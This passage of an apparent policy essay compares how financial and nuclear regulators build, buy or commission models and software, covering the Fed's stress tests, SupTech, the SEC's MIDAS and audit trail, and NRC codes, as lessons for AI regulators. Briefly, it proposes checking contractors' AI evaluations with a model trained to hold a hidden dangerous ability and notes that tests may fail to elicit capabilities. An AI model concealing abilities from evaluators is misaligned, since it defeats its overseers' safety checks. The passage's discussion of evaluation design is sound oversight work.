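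Britain's version is due to start on 1 January 2027 at 60% and to reach 72.5% in 2030. The United States proposed a similar floor in 2023 but did not finalise it, and Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told senators in February that the Fed was still considering changes to its Basel III framework. American law already has a stricter safeguard, which requires the largest banks to calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and the standardised method, and to meet whichever is higher.

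### The Federal Reserve's own models

American supervisors also do some of the measuring themselves. In stress tests that began during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses 21 models of its own, covering losses on loans and trading, income, expenses and the resulting capital, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The banks supply detailed data on what they own. The Fed combines these data with a scenario that specifies, for example, how far unemployment rises, and projects each bank's capital over nine quarters.

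The Fed assumes in its models that a bank's balance sheet stays the same size throughout the test, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending in a recession. The first of the Fed's seven design principles is independence from the banks' own projections. The largest banks must also run their own tests with the same scenarios, so the Fed can compare their projections with its own.

Since 2020 the results have helped set a binding requirement, the stress capital buffer. It equals the fall in a bank's capital ratio from the start of the test to its lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio fell from 12% to 9.5% and its dividends came to 0.6%, its buffer would be 3.1%. A model that overstated the fall by one percentage point would require a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets to hold an extra $10 billion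 in capital.

The stress test shifts the conflict of interest from a bank's estimates to the data it reports. A bank that wants a lower requirement can choose a more favourable estimate under the IRB approach, but in the stress test it has to change what it owns or report false data. Examiners can check a loan's size or collateral more easily than a forecast.

The drawback is that the Fed knows less about each bank than the bank does. It concedes that its models aren't designed to capture every peculiarity of a firm. If a model underestimates the risk of a type of loan, it does so for every bank in the test. A bank that learned of the mistake could buy more of those loans, so it matters how much the banks know about the models.

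### Whether to publish the models

The Fed had long published its scenarios each February. Since 2019 it had also described the structure and key variables of its models, but it had not published everything a bank would need to calculate its own result. In December 2024 bank trade associations sued, arguing that the Fed should release the models and scenarios in draft for public comment. The Fed had just announced that it would do much of this.

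The banks argued that a model that sets a binding capital requirement is legally like a regulation, on which American agencies generally have to invite comment. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, made this argument in a joint letter with other trade groups. Supporters of disclosure also had practical complaints. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Bowman criticized the results for swinging unreasonably from year to year and said banks had no meaningful way to appeal. The Fed argued that outsiders, including academics, could find errors in the models, and that banks could plan better if they knew how a new line of business would affect their capital.

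The leading opponent was Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision. In a September 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), he compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. His best example was the "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s. These short-term contracts would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive, so they made the banks look safer in the test without making them much safer.

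The example supports Barr's argument about gaming, but also shows that partial secrecy didn't prevent gaming, because banks needed to know only roughly what kind of recession to expect. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, which suggests that people who examine how a bank produced its result are as important as a secret model.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, raised two further problems that apply to any regulator's test. Banks will object to the parts of a model that are too harsh but not to those that are too lenient, so public comment may gradually weaken the model. And if every change needs a round of comment, the models may fall behind new risks. In his speech, he had pointed to the stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies. Those tests became formulaic before 2008 and missed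 the growing danger. He also worried that banks would copy the Fed's models and neglect their own, so that the Fed and the banks would all miss the same risks.

Barr preferred to separate the stress test from the capital requirement. Fixed rules would set the buffers, and the Fed could keep its models private, change them quickly and try several scenarios a year. Because the models would no longer directly affect capital, the legal case for publishing them would disappear. Barr acknowledged that fixed rules would suit individual banks less well.

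Banks will probably use detailed knowledge of the models to reduce their capital requirements. Barr noted that even the Fed expected more gaming under its proposal, though it did not estimate how much. But the accountability argument is hard to dismiss when an undisclosed error can cost a bank billions. Barr's alternative accounts for both concerns, and its main drawback is a less precise capital rule.

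### What the Fed decided in 2025 and 2026

On 24 October 2025 the Fed issued two proposals, one on the models and the disclosure process and the other on the scenarios for 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). Barr cast the only vote against. The Fed posted the models' equations, variables and coefficients when it asked for comments. Barr objected that it should first have asked whether to publish them, since it could not take the details back.

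The proposals also changed the credit, market and operational risk models. Barr calculated that the new versions would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers until 2027 so it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the freeze the stagnation he had predicted. He also complained that several model changes had already made the 2026 test less severe. In its June account of the test, the Federal Reserve (2026) describes the models as largely unchanged.

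The Federal Reserve Board adopted the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models, and it will average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, that the averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading operations will face two sets of market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count.

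Barr was again the only dissenter. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, called the test increasingly hollow and said the Fed should use it to look for weaknesses instead of to set capital. All the large banks had passed the 2026 test and then made record payouts to shareholders, which could mean that the test was weak but could equally mean that the banking system was strong.

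An AI regulator that used confidential tests to block releases could expect a similar lawsuit. It could still keep its tasks secret and publish the rest, as the British institute does with Inspect. The Fed has largely given up that option, since it now publishes even its draft scenarios.

The one model still unsettled projects banks' income from sources other than interest, such as fees. The Fed opened a 60-day comment period on it when it issued the final rules. Barr had criticised the 2025 version because it relied on the banking industry's own estimates, which gave banks a reason to make them more optimistic. Publishing the equations won't solve that problem. Even a supervisor with its own models depends on banks' numbers, and needs software to collect them and find the ones that look wrong.

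## Software for financial supervisors: built, bought or supplied by industry

Banks send their supervisors far more figures than anyone could read. SupTech, short for supervisory technology, is the software that supervisors use to collect these figures, check them and work out which banks need attention. A bank might file its accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each number so that a computer can recognise it. The software tests whether the totals agree, combines the report with other data and compares the bank with its rivals. If the bank's bad loans are growing unusually fast, the software can flag the increase, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate.

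Peru's financial supervisor uses software to sort customer complaints and social media posts by topic, according to Central Banking's *Regtech and suptech in central banks 2026 case studies* (2026). The country's financial intelligence unit uses another tool to trace links between people and payments in money-laundering cases.

*Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 171 authorities in 107 countries using SupTech by 2024, up from 54 authorities in 2022. Only a few have said it is integral to their supervision. Still, far more public bodies have had to choose between building and buying SupTech than between building and buying AI tests.

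### Who builds it

In the summer of 2023, the Bank for International Settlements surveyed 50 financial authorities in 45 jurisdictions. All but three were working on suptech, or software for financial supervisors. Prenio, Pustelnikov and Yeo (2024) conclude in *Building a more diverse suptech ecosystem* that authorities rely mostly on their own resources and much less on vendors. In the survey, 82% built tools internally, but half also worked actively with private firms, so vendors matter more than that conclusion suggests.

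The authorities built their own software mostly for practical reasons. They had organisational and legal constraints, and many lacked the infrastructure to work securely with outsiders. Half had never explored open-source development, and another quarter said internal barriers, such as security policies that forbid it, made it difficult. As a result, many authorities have separately written software for the same purpose. AI testers have done better at sharing, since METR and Apollo Research both build on the British institute's Inspect.

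In a companion survey of 25 vendors, about half said they couldn't see what authorities needed, and about half complained that the market was too small. In dealing with authorities, 68% had trouble with the procurement process and 52% with departments that worked in isolation from each other. Only 16% found it hard to adapt a product to a particular authority. Vendors have an interest in blaming their customers, but the answers suggest that slow purchasing keeps them out more than unusual requirements do.

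Vendors concentrate on regulatory reporting, the collection and checking of banks' returns. Authorities are relatively more active in building tools to assess a bank's financial risk or analyse its business model. This division of labour is sensible because returns have a fixed format and many customers need software for them, while each supervisor judges for itself what makes a bank risky.

In newer data from 2024, Gambacorta and colleagues found that 38 of 70 authorities combined in-house development with outside suppliers, 22 only built in-house, and 10 relied entirely on outsiders. A small survey by the trade publication Central Banking the same year found the same order among eight users, with four combining both approaches, three building in-house and one relying on outsiders. The surveys used different questions, so they don't show that authorities have moved away from building, but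 they do show that most supervisors don't simply choose between building and buying.

### What goes with more tools

Gambacorta and colleagues also examined which kinds of authorities use a lot of SupTech. They used survey answers from 112 authorities in 97 countries. For each of 104 possible uses, an authority reported whether it had a feasibility test, a working prototype or a tool in regular use. The average authority had about seven tools in regular use, but many had none.

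Because many authorities have no tools, the researchers used a two-step "hurdle" model. The first step estimates the chance that an authority has at least one tool. The second estimates how many tools an authority has if it has any. Both steps account for the authority's size, type and region, and the development of its country's financial system.

Supervisors that only oversee banks were more likely than central banks to have a tool in regular use, perhaps because supervision didn't have to compete with monetary policy for funding. Among authorities with at least one tool in regular use, those with a dedicated SupTech unit had 6.5 more tools than those without. Authorities with written strategies for data, digital change and SupTech had about 20 more than those with none of the three.

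These are correlations from a single survey. A SupTech unit may lead an authority to deploy more tools, but an authority with many tools also has more reason to set up a unit to manage them, and an ambitious director could be responsible for both. The results on strategies are especially hard to interpret causally. Having just one of the three strategies was associated with eight or nine fewer tools, yet it's hard to see how a data strategy would stop an authority from deploying software. With 112 authorities divided among eight combinations of strategies, some groups must have been very small. The study also counts tools without measuring whether they helped supervisors identify failing banks.

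In one comparison, authorities that relied entirely on outside suppliers were about 62 percentage points less likely to be working on AI than those that built everything themselves. The researchers suggest that supervisors distrust proprietary AI tools whose workings they can't see. But the comparison covers only 36 authorities, and the gap was in early experiments, with no clear difference in AI tools in full use. The gap may instead arise because authorities with skilled programmers are more likely both to build software and to experiment.

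### Three supervisors' choices

Officials in Qatar, Brazil and Peru explained their reasoning to Central Banking in 2026. They were discussing their own projects in a sponsored feature, so they had reason to present those projects well.

The Qatar Financial Centre Regulatory Authority builds its software in-house. Its development team belongs to the supervisory division and makes up just under 10% of the division's staff, a share it expects to rise towards 15%. The team controls the tools it makes, while the IT department runs the platform they run on. This takes a lot of staff, but it should mean that someone can maintain a tool after its author leaves. The team still depends on outside products. It is moving to a commercial analytics platform and uses Microsoft and Google cloud services that the government negotiated.

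Brazil's central bank often buys its software. It learned from early pilots that a ready-made product can save time and money, and it now builds its own tools only when it can't find a suitable product, for example to combine confidential data from several sources. Before buying, it compares the cost of licences and of depending on the vendor with the cost of open-source software that its own staff could maintain.

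Peru's supervisor bought some of its tools and assembled others from public code. None was ready to use, and staff spent a lot of time adapting them to the way supervisors work. Officials also complain of dependence on vendors and difficulty adding new functions. These complaints are probably the most reliable part of the interviews, because the feature they appear in otherwise promotes the technology. They suggest that a supervisor that buys software still needs people who understand both the software and supervision.

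### Vendors that serve both sides

Prenio and colleagues observe that SupTech vendors often also sell compliance software to banks, and that they often develop the two products together. One advantage is that a vendor that knows how banks produce their reports can make software that reads them correctly.

Buying from a vendor that supplies banks also creates a conflict of interest. There are many more banks than supervisors, so the vendor may earn most of its money from banks and hesitate to sell the supervisor a check that would embarrass those banks. A vendor that knows exactly which figures trigger a warning could also help a bank stay just below the trigger, much as American banks used macro hedges to improve their stress test results. If the vendor misreads a rule, the bank's software will make the mistake and the supervisor's software will accept it.

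Qatar's regulator limits what vendors learn by giving them only non-confidential information about what it expects. A supervisor could also set the warning thresholds without the vendor and test the software on made-up reports to see which planted errors it catches. An AI regulator could test a contractor's evaluation in the same way, using a model it had trained to have a hidden dangerous ability.

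In Austria, the largest banking groups jointly own the supplier, AuRep, which runs a shared platform between their systems and the central bank's. Each bank enters detailed data in an agreed format, and the platform turns the data into the reports that the central bank requires. The banks don't each have to pay for the same conversion, and the central bank gets figures that are easier to compare.

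The banks' ownership of AuRep matters less than their control of a risk model would, because AuRep converts data and the authorities still judge the risk. Its main weakness is that a conversion error could affect most of the banking system at once. Comparing the banks wouldn't reveal such an error, just as it wouldn't reveal one shared by all their risk models, so the central bank would need to trace some figures back to the banks' own records.

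### MIDAS, which the SEC bought from a trading firm

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, has tried both buying a system and ordering the industry to supply one. It began both projects after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the futures regulator took until 30 September to publish their analysis of the crash. Collecting the data and reconstructing events took dozens of people many weeks.

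| | MIDAS | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Contract in June 2012 | SEC rule in July 2012 |
| Supplier | Tradeworx, later MayStreet | The exchanges and FINRA, through a contractor |
| Who pays | The SEC | The exchanges and brokers |
| Data | Feeds that exchanges already provided | New reports from exchanges and brokers |
| In operation | 2013 | Fully in July 2024 |
| Cost | $2.5 million for the first year | $248 million budgeted for 2025 |

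The SEC wanted an existing product for MIDAS, its Market Information Data Analytics System, and Gregg Berman, the official in charge, said buying one took the agency "from zero to 60 in one fell swoop". The SEC's *Market Data Solution* (2012) records that the agency awarded $2.5 million to Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, whose computers trade in fractions of a second. American Banker's *SEC to Monitor Stock Markets in Real Time* explains that Tradeworx had built such a system before and would host it for the SEC, so there were no development costs.

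The ordinary public record of the stock market shows trades and the best available prices. MIDAS also collects orders at other prices, and every change and cancellation. According to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024), the system collects about a billion records a day, timed to the microsecond. An SEC official said in Markets Media's *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* that the data work that followed the flash crash would take a few days or less with this system.

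The choice of supplier attracted attention because the SEC regulates Tradeworx's business, as WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* pointed out. A trading firm that hosts its regulator's system might learn what the regulator is looking for. In theory, it could also leave out records of its own misconduct, but this would be risky because the data came from the exchanges and the SEC could ask them for it again. The SEC could therefore check the data more easily than it could check what Tradeworx's staff had noticed about the SEC's searches.

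A greater problem emerged when the contract came up for renewal. The SEC's *Intent to Sole Source MIDAS* (June 2017) announced that the agency would negotiate only with Tradeworx because no other available supplier had the necessary capabilities and experience, including time-stamped market data going back to 2008. Rivals had one week to prove that they held identical data. A competitor that had started collecting data when the SEC signed its first contract in 2012 would still have lacked the first four years.

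This is vendor lock-in, where a customer can't change suppliers without losing something it needs. The SEC needed the archive more than the software, which another firm could have written. It might have avoided the problem if the first contract had required a complete copy of the data and the right to pass it to another contractor.

The SEC got a new supplier, MayStreet, in November 2019, but only after an acquisition. A-Team Insight's *SEC Contracts MayStreet to Provide Market Data for MIDAS* reports that MayStreet had bought the part of Thesys Technologies, Tradeworx's technology affiliate, that supported the system. MayStreet kept the existing storage and access tools at first, which made the change easier for the SEC's staff but left the SEC dependent on whoever owned those tools.

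### The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC told the industry to build

MIDAS can show that someone placed and cancelled thousands of orders, but not who did it. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was meant to follow each order from the broker who first received it to the final trade. Suppose a broker passes an order to a second broker, who sends parts of it to two exchanges. Each firm reports its own step, and the CAT uses the identifiers on the reports to link them under a single number.

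American exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, regulate their own members under the SEC's supervision. In July 2012 the SEC ordered these bodies to design, build and run the audit trail together. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA reported that the system was complete in July 2024, twelve years after the order.

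They also had to replace their contractor. In 2017 they chose Thesys, whose affiliate Tradeworx had supplied MIDAS, and in 2019 they replaced it with a FINRA subsidiary. Success with MIDAS was evidently a poor guide to performance on a much larger project. FINRA had more relevant experience, having run an earlier audit trail for about two decades, but it was now both one of the bodies in charge of the project and the contractor's parent.

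When the SEC approved the plan, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much. Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system handled 154 trillion events in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the volume was more than ten times the forecast and the cost per million records was about $1.60 instead of the expected $3.80, so the total alone makes the operators look more wasteful than they were.

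The SEC let the operators scale back some functions in September 2025, and their budget for 2026 was about $156 million. This suggests that the SEC's requirements had caused some of the expense. A regulator that orders an industry to build something doesn't pay for extra features, so it has less reason to ask whether they are worth the money.

### Who should pay for the audit trail

The exchanges and FINRA controlled the spending, but a funding plan that the SEC approved in 2023 let them charge all their costs to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour on 25 July. According to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025), the court found the division of costs "arbitrary and capricious",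 the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons, but left the system running.

The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, and the same two parties challenged it within days. The *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported them in May. FINRA filed for new fees on brokers to cover costs from May to December, according to an SEC notice (2026). Another lawsuit, in Texas, challenges the SEC's authority to order the audit trail at all.

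Privacy was also a source of conflict. The original plan would have stored customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers, and critics feared that hackers or the government itself would misuse them. The SEC gradually dropped these requirements and made the change permanent in January 2026. A breach would now do less harm, but the audit trail is also less useful. Investigators still rely on an older system to identify customers, the "electronic blue sheets" that the SEC developed with the industry in the 1980s.

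On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the agency would cancel the 2012 rule and have exchanges and brokers send much the same data directly to the SEC or a body it appoints. Congress would fund the system. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that 29 exchanges and associations would lose their role in running it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

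Much of the industry wants this. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the cost overruns on how the industry bodies govern and fund the system. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and Citadel also supported funding through Congress. These organisations would gain if the present fees ended, so their support is weak evidence that the SEC would run the system better. But their complaint about incentives is sound, because the bodies that approved the budget could charge most of the cost to firms that had little say in it.

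With public funding, Congress could cut the audit trail's budget in a bad year while trading volumes kept rising. CAISI's small budget shows that Congress doesn't always pay for the technical work it wants done. Public ownership also wouldn't necessarily end the SEC's dependence on the industry's staff. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could operate the system for the SEC, which would make sense because the subsidiary's staff know how the system works. The SEC would then need the code, the data and enough engineers of its own to be able to replace the subsidiary, which it lacked with Tradeworx.

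### How far the comparison goes

MIDAS was in use within about a year, while the audit trail took twelve years, but the two projects were too different to show that buying is generally better than making industry build. MIDAS served a few dozen users at one agency and used data that was already for sale. The audit trail needed new reports from thousands of firms, each with its own systems. If the SEC had tried to buy an audit trail in 2012, it would have found no finished product, and the firms would still have had to change their systems. A fairer conclusion is that buying works well when a suitable product exists, and that a regulator should settle who owns the data before it signs a contract.

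AI regulators will accumulate archives too, because testers need old logs to tell whether a new model is more dangerous or a new test is just easier. If a contractor held the only complete set, a regulator could end up in the SEC's position in 2017. This is another reason for the EU AI Office to collect its contractors' full test records as well as the scores.

Only part of an AI regulator's work resembles what SupTech does. Developers could report security incidents or computing use in a standard format, and software could check the reports and flag unusual ones, as it does for banks. But most SupTech processes data whose meaning is already defined. A bank supervisor, for example, knows what a bad loan is before using the software and can check its count against the bank's files.

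An AI evaluator often has to look for abilities that nobody has specified. If a test finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or the tester may have asked the wrong questions or failed to elicit the ability, and there are no files to check the result against. A financial supervisor can judge bought software by running it on cases with known answers, but an AI regulator that did the same would learn only whether the test finds dangers that someone had already imagined. Nuclear regulators face a more similar problem, because they have to predict how a reactor would behave in accidents that have never happened.

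## The US nuclear regulator's computer codes and contracted laboratories

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can't test a reactor by causing a serious accident, so the company that wants a licence calculates what would happen. The NRC's staff can check the answer with their own calculation, called a confirmatory analysis, using computer programs ("codes") that the NRC controls but that national laboratories and universities often wrote.

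| Code | What it calculates | Main developer |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | Nuclear reactions in the fuel, and the heat and radioactive material they leave | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| PARCS | Power across the core as conditions change | Purdue University, later the University of Michigan |
| FRAPCON | Temperature, pressure and deformation inside a fuel rod | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory |
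| TRACE | Flow and temperature of the cooling water | The NRC and its contractors |
| MELCOR | The course of a severe accident | Sandia National Laboratories |
| MACCS | Effects of a radioactive release on people and the environment | Sandia National Laboratories |

The codes depend on one another. According to the NRC, codes such as SCALE and PARCS supply the power levels and decay heat that the codes for cooling water and fuel rods need. The NRC says MELCOR also models how safety systems and plant staff might make an accident less severe.

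The NRC gives its codes for modelling cooling water to partner countries, which test them and report errors. It also lets power companies, reactor vendors and universities use its codes, and charges commercial users $5,000 a year for one level of support. As with Britain's Inspect, wide use helps to expose errors, but agreement between a company and the NRC is less reassuring when both use the same code.

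### A disputed calculation about NuScale's reactor

In 2020 the NRC was reviewing a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. Boron dissolved in the reactor's cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. In some accidents, water would boil in the core and condense elsewhere, leaving most of its boron behind. If enough of this diluted water flowed back into the core, the nuclear reaction could restart.

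A code can calculate only the scenarios that someone thinks of running. The NRC's staff had been asking about dilution for some time, and had sent NuScale a second set of questions after finding an earlier answer inadequate. But NuScale recorded errors in its own analysis only in February 2020, after the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of independent experts, had drawn attention in its meetings to diluted water collecting around the core.

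NuScale's design relied on holes above the core to let water containing boron mix with the rest, and the holes worked only while the water level stayed above them. NuScale also wanted an exemption from a rule about replacing water lost through small leaks, so the NRC had to know whether a slow leak could uncover the holes before emergency cooling started.

According to a supervisor's account published by the NRC, NuScale proposed an analysis under normal conditions and explained that operators would deal with the leak. The staff asked instead for an analysis that assumed no help from operators and allowed for uncertainties. NuScale did this analysis and concluded that the holes would stay covered in every scenario.

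The staff disagreed with parts of NuScale's method, so they ran their own analysis and found one scenario in which the holes could be uncovered. It combined a tiny pipe break, a surrounding pool at 65°F instead of the usual 100°F, and emergency valves at the least favourable end of their tolerance. Even then, the reactor would stay shut down unless one control rod also stuck outside the core, as reviewers normally assume. The staff accepted the exemption because the whole combination was so unlikely.

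The NRC's calculation contradicted NuScale's answer but didn't change the decision. It was still useful, because the staff knew which risk they were accepting. A sceptic could object that the staff relaxed a standard assumption after seeing an awkward result, but they recorded their reasons, so others can judge whether the exception was sensible.

One reviewer, Dr Lu, formally refused to concur with the staff's findings. NuScale had assumed that boron mixed completely in the core. Lu calculated that if only 95% of the water containing boron returned to the core, the reaction could restart after 9 hours with one control rod stuck, or after 20 hours with every rod in place. The supervisor replied that experiments supported the mixing assumption and that NuScale had also shown the reactor would stay shut down under a more cautious assumption. Both worked for the same agency and had the same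 documents, so they were disputing which experiments applied to this reactor.

Lu also warned that pumping water into the reactor after an accident could drive diluted water into the core and damage it. The NRC's research office agreed that one way of pumping in water might cause a sudden surge in power, but considered the necessary conditions highly unlikely. In the NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, the dissenting reviewer traced the problem to the stage when NuScale's experts ranked the physical effects worth studying. The supervisor accepted that NuScale had identified some of these effects late.

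In June the advisory committee still could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety, according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. NuScale replied that the concern came from an extremely conservative analysis. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that by late August the committee and the staff both supported approval, but the committee asked to review several unfinished items, including a way to recover from dilution without restarting the reaction.

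### An old fault in the industry's fuel codes

The NRC's staff were slower to act on a fault they already understood. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, so old fuel is hotter inside than a code designed for new fuel predicts. Experiments at the Halden research reactor in Norway showed this clearly in the 1990s.

Vendors had developed several of their codes before those results existed, tuning them to match other measurements, such as how much gas escapes from the fuel. A code could therefore predict the gas release correctly but underestimate the temperature, as Paul Clifford of the NRC explained in the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013).

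The NRC's own code was ahead of some of the vendors' codes. *FRAPCON-3 Updates, Including Mixed-Oxide Fuel Properties* (Lanning, Beyer and Geelhood, 2005) describes an improved model of how uranium fuel conducts heat. In 2009 the NRC warned the industry that some vendors' codes might still ignore how ageing affects the fuel's ability to conduct heat.

In December 2011 Westinghouse told the NRC that the effect could raise the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel by more than 100°F in the worst loss-of-coolant accident. The NRC treats an error of 50°F as significant. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Asks 11 Plants to Evaluate Fuel Performance under Accident Conditions*, the limit for this temperature is 2,200°F, and 11 plants with Westinghouse fuel models already had predicted peaks above 2,000°F. The NRC asked all 11 for new analyses and said its staff would recommend operating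 restrictions for any plant that could not show it met the rules.

The fault also affected a plan to raise the power of two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida by 15%. Florida Power & Light's *Response to NRC Reactor Systems Branch Request for Additional Information* (2011) presents new calculations with a corrected version of Westinghouse's code. To stay within the temperature limit, the company had to reduce how far the hottest parts of the core could exceed the average, which ruled out some of its planned core designs. The NRC later approved the increase, according to the title of its *Turkey Point 3 and 4 Approved Power Uprate Application Information*. The regulator got a safer result by asking the right question, and the company did the new calculation.

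By the 2013 meeting, the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports on the problem. Some showed little or no effect, and others showed errors of 200 or 300 degrees. One participant asked whether people had known about the problem for 10 or 15 years, and a committee member said they had. The NRC had learned of the problem early because it owned a good code, but the vendors kept using older codes that the NRC had approved.

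Clifford said the staff were considering approvals that would need periodic renewal, which an international review had also recommended. The staff had already required General Electric's fuel business to report every five years on whether new data affected its latest code. Sam Armijo, a committee member, feared that this would lead to endless paperwork over trivial changes.

The meeting also showed a limit to the NRC's independence. Asked why FRAPCON used a simplified model of a fuel rod, Ken Geelhood of Pacific Northwest said the NRC typically "doesn't do much more than what the vendors do". Graham Wallis, the committee's consultant, objected that an effect might matter even if the regulations ignored it. If the NRC and the vendors make the same simplification, a confirmatory analysis is unlikely to reveal any resulting error.

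### Why national laboratories do the work

Few organisations have the equipment and patience that fuel research needs. A committee member estimated that a test rod takes seven or eight years to irradiate, and researchers then need shielded rooms to open it. Experts also have to work on a code long enough to explain its history. Geelhood helped write the 2005 report on FRAPCON and was still answering questions about the code eight years later.

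In 1998 the NRC looked for organisations that could replace the Energy Department's laboratories in 28 technical areas. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reports that 72 companies and universities offered their services. The staff found a workable alternative in 24 areas, but none for research on digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage or fuel behaviour. Many of the companies that offered help with decommissioning and waste had fewer than 100 employees, so one NRC project could have used up a company's whole capacity.

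The NRC still needs staff who can direct the laboratories and interpret their results. In the NuScale review, they had to recognise that normal conditions were too generous a basis for the analysis. For another check, NRC researchers used a temperature difference predicted by TRACE to calculate how fast steam would condense, then converted this into extra flow and power and found that the effect was trivial. A contractor could have run TRACE for them, but someone still had to know which of its outputs was relevant.

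### The law on conflicts of interest

Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 1978, governs whom the NRC can hire for research, development, evaluation and technical support. The U.S. Code's *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* requires a contractor to first disclose any interests that could affect its advice, and to ensure that subcontractors with more than $10,000 of work also comply. The NRC can sign the contract if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that the contract's terms avoid one. Otherwise, it can still sign if it decides that doing so is in the country's best interests and adds terms to reduce the conflict.

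In 2005 Congress added a broader exception, which lets the NRC hire the Energy Department, or an organisation that runs one of its facilities, even when nothing can reduce a conflict of interest, provided there is "adequate justification". This matters because Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest all belong to the Energy Department, which also promotes nuclear power and supports the development of new reactors.

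The three laboratories are federally funded research and development centres. Federal purchasing rules have long required such centres to be objective, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs to the agency that sponsors them. In return they get long-term agreements and unusual access to government information. The Energy Department sponsors these laboratories, so the rules protect it better than they protect the NRC.

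The NRC had its own centre for nuclear waste research. According to Travers, the NRC gave the centre some work on spent fuel after finding that an Energy Department laboratory would have a significant conflict of interest. However, the centre's charter limited what other work it could take on.

Switching to private firms would not have solved the problem. In 23 of the 24 areas with alternatives, some candidates had potential conflicts, usually because they had worked for companies that the NRC regulates. In seven areas, every suitable candidate had them. Travers surveyed the market and did not audit past research, so these figures show how common potential conflicts were but not whether they had biased any results. They explain why the law allows exceptions, since a strict ban would have left the NRC without help in some areas.

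### Fewer staff and new kinds of reactor

The NRC has recently lost many of the people who could question a laboratory or an applicant. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A 2024 law had given the NRC powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the power to award bonuses, giving 18 people a total of $335,000 for performance. It had also repeatedly delayed a planning tool meant to show which skills it lacks.

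The NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors and is under pressure to decide faster. An executive order of May 2025 required it to streamline licensing and balance safety against the benefits of new nuclear technology, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The order also called for a reorganisation, according to CATF's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC responded by proposing to rewrite its licensing and oversight rules.

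In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors reuse data from the Energy and Defense Departments. The effort had worried lawmakers and other organisations (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Reusing good data can save years of work, but the NRC's staff will have to judge whether a test of one reactor applies to another, as they did with NuScale. The rule could also worsen the conflict of interest if a laboratory that produced data for the Energy Department later advised the NRC on the same design.

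The NRC began to prepare its codes much earlier. A draft plan from the NRC (2019) lists what MELCOR, SCALE and MACCS could not yet model in reactors that don't use ordinary water for cooling. It rates how ready SCALE was for several types, including reactors that use molten salt or liquid sodium. Starting early gave the laboratories time to fill the gaps before a company was waiting for a decision. But a finished code is of limited use if the agency loses the staff who know when to doubt its results.

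### What an AI regulator could copy

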